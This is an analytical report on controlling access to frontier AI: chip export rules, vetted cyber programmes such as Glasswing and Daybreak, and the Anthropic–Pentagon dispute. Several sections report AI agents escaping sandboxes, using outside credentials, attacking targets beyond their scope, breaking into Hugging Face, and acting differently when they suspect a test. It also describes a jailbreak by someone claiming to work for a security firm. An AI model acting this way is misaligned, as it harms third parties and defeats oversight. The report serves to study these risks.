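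The duty continues after delivery. Suppose the operator of a data centre in Brazil lawfully buys chips to serve local customers, then a year later rents most of them to a Chinese company. The chips haven't moved, but the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centres run by American companies abroad are not exempt.

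Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that applying by that date is not enough. Operators therefore depend on how quickly the government processes their applications.

The rule also requires companies to look beyond their direct customers. If a data centre rents chips to a Dutch firm with no Chinese owner, and that firm uses them to train a model for a Chinese company or merely provides a model to one, that use can count towards the limit. The data centre's operator may therefore have to ask an AI provider who its customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many existing contracts do not give operators the right to this information.

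Chip suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers' identity and ownership and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), keep records of it. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Suppliers therefore have little to gain from not asking. Before the new rule, Mondaq (2026) put civil penalties for export violations at about $370,000 each or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, with up to 20 years in prison for serious crimes.

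The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. No licence is needed if the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipments.

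### How many chips are 12 million units?

The licence requirement applies when the restricted companies get access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a very common AI chip, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

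1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

TechCrunch estimates about 750, according to The Vanguard USA. The same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds gives the following numbers for three generations of its chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | 334 |

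Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s could train a model like the original GPT-3 in about 12 days. They would need about two years for a model that takes 60 times as much computation, which is roughly what outside estimates suggest for GPT-4. Companies that train today's best models use far more chips, so the rule also covers projects well below the leading edge. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set the limit for licence-free small orders more than twice as high.

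For distillation, however, the threshold is high. If a company already has a model with 30 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token), training that model once on 16 million exchanges of 3,000 tokens each would take 758 H100s about eight hours, or 76 of them a little over three days. Anthropic argues that limits on chips also limit distillation. This is probably true when a company uses Claude to create practice tasks and then trains on them by trial and error, which takes much more computing, but the argument is weak when the company simply copies Claude's answers.

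The rule is unclear about whether a data-centre operator must add up the computing power rented by separate customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, each is far below the threshold, but together they use about 15.8 million units.

A single customer might also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. The customer would have 3,500 chips, but none of the operators would pass the threshold, because the rule counts data centres together only if they are linked and share work as a unified whole. Splitting the chips this way slows the training of a large model, since the chips must constantly exchange results over slow connections between sites. It matters much less for running a finished model or doing many small experiments.

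Nvidia had started to set limits before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the company now requires its partners to provide 51% of their services to clients who are not Chinese. Meeting that condition would not satisfy the new rule, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times as many as the threshold allows without a licence.

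### Whether the department had the power

The Commerce Department regulates exports, and it is open to dispute whether renting out a chip's computing power is an export. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity did not fall under its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud services. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it had been waiting in the Senate for more than ten months when the rule came out. Support for the bill will make it harder for the department to argue in court that it already had this authority. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

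Even more controversially, the department maintains that some earlier rentals were already illegal, for example where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it wants the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the department's earlier guidance has good reason to feel badly treated.

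American policy on direct sales has meanwhile loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review in January. The new rule is not an outright ban, because the government will also consider applications to rent case by case. It also appears not to cover foreign companies that rent chips inside the United States, which were the main concern of the 2024 proposal.

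### The case against asking

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposes broad know-your-customer duties for AI. It bases much of its case on the experience of banks. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, with the customer's name, address and identity document. Cato's figures for a single year are $59 billion in compliance costs, 28 million reports and 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one investigation for every 100,000 reports.

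The comparison makes the system look worse than it is, because other agencies also use bank reports and nobody can count the criminals the system deterred. But Congress has complained since the 1990s that the number of reports hinders law enforcement. An AI provider fined for missing a dangerous customer, but not for reporting a harmless one, would have the same reason as a bank to report too much.

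Cato's privacy objection is strongest when a provider asks what customers are doing as well as who they are. A company that tests its own network with a rented model might have to describe those tests, and a thief who obtained such descriptions from thousands of firms could learn from them which systems have weak points. A law could require customers to prove their identity without describing their work. Still, a provider that holds both names and logs can connect them, and Anthropic has shown that it can trace individual researchers who did not give their names.

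Checks can also discourage people from asking lawful questions. Security researchers and journalists often need to know how an attack works, and Cato expects many of them to stop asking, or to move to foreign or open-weight models, if they think the government may read a record of their questions. A provider could reduce this problem by letting people use a model under a pseudonym for ordinary purposes and checking identities only for large volumes or dangerous abilities. This would help those researchers and journalists the least, though, because people investigating cyberattacks would be among the first to need an identity check.

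The last objection is evasion. Bank customers split their deposits to stay below $10,000, and users of AI can spread their work over several accounts or providers. Cato concludes that identity checks would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", since honest firms will answer truthfully and criminals will lie. This describes a simple questionnaire well, but it is less convincing against checks that require documents, which a liar has to forge, buy or borrow. The sellers of access to 20,000 false accounts were running a business, and higher costs per account would presumably drive away some of their customers, though a state intelligence service would pay.

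A rule is easier to justify when it affects few people. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, a customer who rents 758 H100s all year pays about $20 million. Checking who owns that customer costs little by comparison, and few students or journalists will ever face such a check. The same check would be hard to justify for somebody who spends $20 a month on a chatbot.

Cato itself accepts identity checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. The developer has few customers to check, and they have a strong reason to put up with the paperwork. The developer also has the most to lose in this case if a partner leaves an access key in a public place.

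## Models rented only to vetted customers: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber

In April 2026 Anthropic rented Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at breaking into software, to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The Cato Institute accepts identity checks for this kind of limited release. OpenAI took a similar course that summer, and in November it began renting GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit software flaws, to a small group of approved security teams.

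### Why the two companies held back

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that may let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. A company may write an exploit to confirm that a flaw in its own software is real, and its requests to an AI model can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic had already faced this difficulty in the espionage campaign.

This mattered less while models were poor at such work, but they improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' score in capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into practice systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

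Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

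Anthropic reported these results itself, but the makers of all three programs have since repaired the flaws, so outsiders can examine them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Readers cannot verify the total until Anthropic publishes those details, which it can do once the flaws are repaired. Anyone can then recompute the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had the same details in April.

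In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known computer security writer Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic withheld the details. The published examples show that Mythos could find serious flaws, but not that a competitor's model would have missed them, and the security benchmark in Anthropic's announcement compared Mythos only with the company's own Opus 4.6. If models on general sale could do the same work, holding Mythos back protected very little.

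### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose maintainers are often unpaid.

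At first, partners had to keep what they found within the programme. This was awkward because companies use much of the same software, so a flaw that one partner finds may also endanger an outsider. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the rules to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, as long as they disclosed them responsibly.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program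 to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

The partners found far more flaws than anyone could fix quickly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) counts at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on 33 reports from some of the partners. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The partners did not all sort their findings in the same way, so the total is approximate even for those who reported.

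Schneier wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. A few days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the bottleneck. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Suppose a supplier of water-control software learns of 1,000 serious flaws and can repair 100 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, 400 flaws will still be unrepaired. The supplier would benefit more from help with writing and testing repairs than from a better search, which would only lengthen its list. Many partners have used Mythos to write patches.

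### One model under two names

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to sell Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, nobody else had either. On 9 June it put Fable 5 on general sale and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic did warn that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

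Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Classifiers on Fable look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5, which it initially rented only to Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, under half the price of Mythos Preview.

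The design lets Anthropic sell one expensive model to millions of people and decide how much of it each customer can use. But anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers has a model about as capable as the restricted one. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one widely.

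The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes everyone who uses Fable for contracts or spreadsheets, so it is a poor measure of how often a security tester or a biologist got the weaker model. The classifiers affected biologists especially, because Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, and diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

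Anthropic has kept this arrangement, except during a suspension of nearly three weeks in June that followed a US government order. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions are again one model, now priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than version 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

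### The programme that took in Glasswing

By the autumn Anthropic was running two schemes for security professionals. Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program gave approved teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company combined them on 6 October. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest of the new programme's three tiers, according to a notice on Anthropic's Glasswing page, so the new programme has replaced Glasswing as the way to get Mythos for security work.

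The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which the US government helps to review |
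| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos. Individuals must show government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A firm that tests other companies' security needs further proof for Red Team Access, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without such proof can instead show that they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and have done recent work for a client.

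Anthropic tested the access tiers on Opus 5.5 with ten multi-stage attack exercises, giving the model five attempts at each. Without approved access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat reports that the model succeeded in 67.6% of attempts with no safeguards.

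In this test, Red Team Access removed all the protection that the classifiers provide, although Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, the tier relies on vetting customers and monitoring them afterwards, and the test measured neither. The spies who ran attacks through Claude in 2025 only had to tell it that they worked for a security firm. They would now need a registered company with a plausible record, which an intelligence service has the money and time to set up.

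The programme deals with stolen keys more directly. Members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen from an old file will probably have expired. Defense Access bans long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Red Team customers must also confirm that they run background checks on staff, work only on devices the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network connections. But applicants attest to these measures themselves, so Anthropic relies partly on their word.

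Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for its clients, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that would let the firm's clients query the model themselves. These rules prevent one approved company from passing its access to many unapproved ones, which is how unauthorised resellers of Claude made their money.

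### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for trusted security teams. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, provides OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Those models are still trained to refuse much offensive work, so Daybreak Red offers separate models trained to refuse less. Anthropic's tiers, by contrast, mostly change the safeguards around one model.

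OpenAI measured the difference with requests for help in, for example, bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself refused them. These refusals fit Blue's purpose, but some defenders need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

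In August OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in September that the company was releasing Astra broadly but restricting its cyber abilities. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

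The new model went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists the controls. By default, API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved. This blocks the use of a stolen key from elsewhere, but not by a thief who has already broken into the customer's network. OpenAI also monitors specifically for cyber misuse, checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits requests that could severely harm essential services. It had already required individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys from September.

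OpenAI reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla also rated the Firefox flaws as serious, but outsiders have verified little else. International Business Times reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but The Vanguard USA relays a report that the software's owners had patched everything. A proposed patch does not protect anyone until the maintainers accept it and users install it.

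The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. Many criminal groups could afford that, so the price would do little to keep the model from them if OpenAI sold it openly.

### Who gets the head start

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an approach in which a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and, if it finds them, limits access to vetted users and uses, in addition to monitoring use and protecting the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have since had to work out practical rules, such as which documents an applicant must show and how many employees may share the access. They also had to decide whom to admit first, which is harder to defend than those rules.

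The argument for a limited release is that a few organisations maintain software that nearly everyone uses. When Microsoft, Apple or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, a clinic in a poor country benefits even if its staff have never heard of Mythos. Giving the model to these organisations first protects more people than giving it to the same number of clinics.

However, the clinic has to install the update. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so a fix can put those who are slow to update at greater risk. Many organisations also run software that nobody else uses, and no Glasswing partner will check it for them. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it was still a "huge, open question" how much the project would help people with fewer resources.

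The reported list of countries in the June group somewhat supports that worry. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats the Financial Times' list of 14 countries, which Anthropic would not confirm. Thirteen are rich countries in Europe, East Asia, North America and Oceania, and the other is India. None is in Africa or Latin America. A partner's software may be used in many more countries, but nobody there could use the model to check their own systems.

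Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had given access to about 200. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), said that such limited access "barely moves the needle for the industry". He welcomed Fable's general release for that reason, although Fable routes most cyber work to a weaker model.

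Access also has commercial value. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their competitors outside Glasswing went without the model for months. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also among the early users of GPT-6 Cyber. Both AI companies had a respectable reason to choose them, since their products protect many other businesses, but a small security firm with a better product would have struggled to get in. Ji asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI should run such partnerships, when governments have traditionally organised this kind of cooperation. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work. In December the company was still running the programme and reserved the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, although the US government helped review the highest tier.

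The inequality has become less severe. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid Claude plan can now apply for Defense Access and should hear back within two days. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it has promised $1 billion in credits, ten times what Anthropic offered at Glasswing's launch, aimed at government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Credits cost a provider less than their face value and can only be spent on its own product, but a small water company may be unable to use such a tool without them, and it would still need somebody to fix the flaws the model finds.

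### Drexler's case for bounded services

Vetting helps a provider judge a customer's intentions, but not whether the customer's agent will follow its instructions. An agent testing one company's network may find a password for a supplier's network, and what it does next depends on its training and the barriers around it.

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that much of this danger is avoidable. He expected companies to develop many separate services, each of which would do a bounded task with limited time and resources and then deliver a result. Many writers had instead assumed that very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing long-term goals of its own. A service that designs a bridge doesn't need the goal of getting it built. People could combine such services to do nearly anything, including developing new services,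 and could compare and check the results at each step. Drexler accepted that some services would be agents, but he saw them as one kind of product among many and didn't think progress depended on them.

Watson for Oncology fits his description because its list, even if wrong, did not affect the patient until the doctor acted on it. The software could not order the drugs itself. GPT-3's original API was similar, since it returned only text.

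Security testing is harder to divide in this way. To find out whether a flaw is exploitable, an agent has to run programs, look at the results and try something else, perhaps hundreds of times. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of the benefit. So the customer gives the agent tools and writes down which machines it may access. The limit on the task is then partly an instruction that the agent might not follow.

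### How often agents went out of bounds

In OpenAI's tests, which left out the safety instructions it normally gives a deployed model, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its limits in 5.51% of the runs that the company graded. For GPT-6 Cyber the figure was 0.07%. This nearly 80-fold reduction suggests that training can do a great deal to keep an agent within its limits.

Even 0.07% adds up when many people use the model. If the rate held in real work and the runs were independent, a customer who started 1,000 of them would have a 50% chance that at least one went out of bounds:

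1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1,000 ≈ 0.50

If 2,000 Daybreak members each started ten runs a day, about 14 runs a day would do so. Many of these might be trivial, and adding the missing safety instructions would presumably lower the rate. The rate could also be higher in practice, because OpenAI chose the test and had trained the model on a simulation of the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. A real network may offer opportunities to do so that no simulation included.

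Anthropic has published a different measure, based on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Its models could solve most of the scenarios only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour. Mythos 5.2 also described its situation as a possible test more often than earlier Claude models did. If models behave better when they treat a situation as a possible test, some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour harder to predict.

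Results from outside the companies are less encouraging. In September, AISI published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from someone else, in 29.2% of runs. It did so without being asked, against targets outside the task's scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off.

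OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Campus Technology reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both results can be true, because most coding tasks offer no opportunity for a supply-chain attack. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it rises when a model becomes more skilled as well as when it becomes more willing, though the harm to a victim is the same in either case.

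AISI ran its test with the classifiers switched off, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary Astra customer would experience. They are more relevant to vetted customers, because those customers apply for looser safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber has since had further training, so 29.2% is not an estimate of its behaviour, but the test shows why a provider can't rely on vetting alone. If an honest bank's agent attacks a supplier, the bank has caused a break-in that nobody would have predicted from a background check on its staff.

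OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Newer models are therefore not always better at staying within scope, despite the falling rates that both companies publish. The decision supports testing before release, though outsiders know about it only because of a newspaper report.

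### Limits that do not depend on the agent

This is compatible with Drexler's argument for limits built into the service, and the two companies still sell some services of this kind. Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and tracks the repairs, and Anthropic lets its enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic presumably allows this because the product limits what they can ask for, much as OpenAI once preferred GPT-3 applications that were not open-ended.

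The weakness in Drexler's argument is that the safer product may lose customers to the more useful one. A security team will often pay more for an agent that carries out a whole test overnight than for a list of possible flaws that its staff must check by hand. If attackers use agents, defenders will also find it hard to insist on approving each step.

Customers can restore some of the limits themselves. If a firewall lets the agent connect only to the 20 machines in a test, the agent's mistakes are much less likely to affect anyone else. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to restrict outgoing connections, which protects against the agent's mistakes as well as dishonest employees. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep security work away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to test the barriers regularly. The testing matters because barriers can fail. The models that broke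 into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI itself had set up.

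## When the US government decides who may be a customer

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose the members of their restricted programmes themselves. For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government took over part of that choice. It barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI agreed to offer a new model first to customers the administration had approved. By then, Anthropic and the government had spent three months in court over whether a provider may forbid its own government from using a model in certain ways.

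### Two uses the contract ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special versions named Claude Gov, which it gets through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), after delivery Anthropic cannot see what officials ask the model, change the model or shut it down. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

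This is closer to handing over a copy than to renting. Anthropic could not suspend an account or filter a request, so it had to rely on its contract and the model's training. The contract was permissive by Anthropic's standards. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding.

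In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put the same clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept it. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that the department needs it.

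Amodei refused. On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Defense Department, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

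### Who should set limits on military use

The government mainly argues that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, so a company that adds its own limits to those laws gets a say in military operations that nobody gave it. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it would be a poor arrangement for an officer with minutes to decide. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*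 (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It said Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An official may lawfully read one person's public posts, for example, but a model could read everybody's and build a file on each person. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also pointed out that a government that dislikes a model's limits can choose not to buy it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

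The limit on weapons is easier to defend than the limit on surveillance. A manufacturer that says its product is unfit for some purpose gives the buyer useful information, and Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures than the department does. By the same reasoning, the limit should end once the model becomes reliable enough. The limit on surveillance is a judgement about what the law ought to allow. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, but it has the same right as any business to refuse work it objects to.

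The importance of that right depends on how many suppliers there are. If every leading provider refused the same work, a few companies would in effect be making national policy, and the government's complaint would be strong. But Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. That is a good reason for the department to buy from them, and it makes punishing Anthropic harder to justify.

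### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic went to court on 9 March, challenging one designation in California and the other in Washington. The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the lawsuit against Workday. On 26 March she stopped the government from enforcing the measures while the case continued. The government appealed on 2 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

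On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

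The evidence in that case was unusually bad for the government. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the public announcements. In it, he called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Agencies were also talking with Anthropic about how to use Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

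The Washington case ended differently. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the second designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because it applied a different law.

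| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won |
| Practical effect | No ban across the whole government or on contractors' unrelated business | No Claude in work for the Defense Department |

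The 2018 law covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That reading is very broad, since every software company arranges how its product works. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply chain risk, since a saboteur would be unlikely to do what Anthropic did and write its two limits into the contract, where the department could read them.

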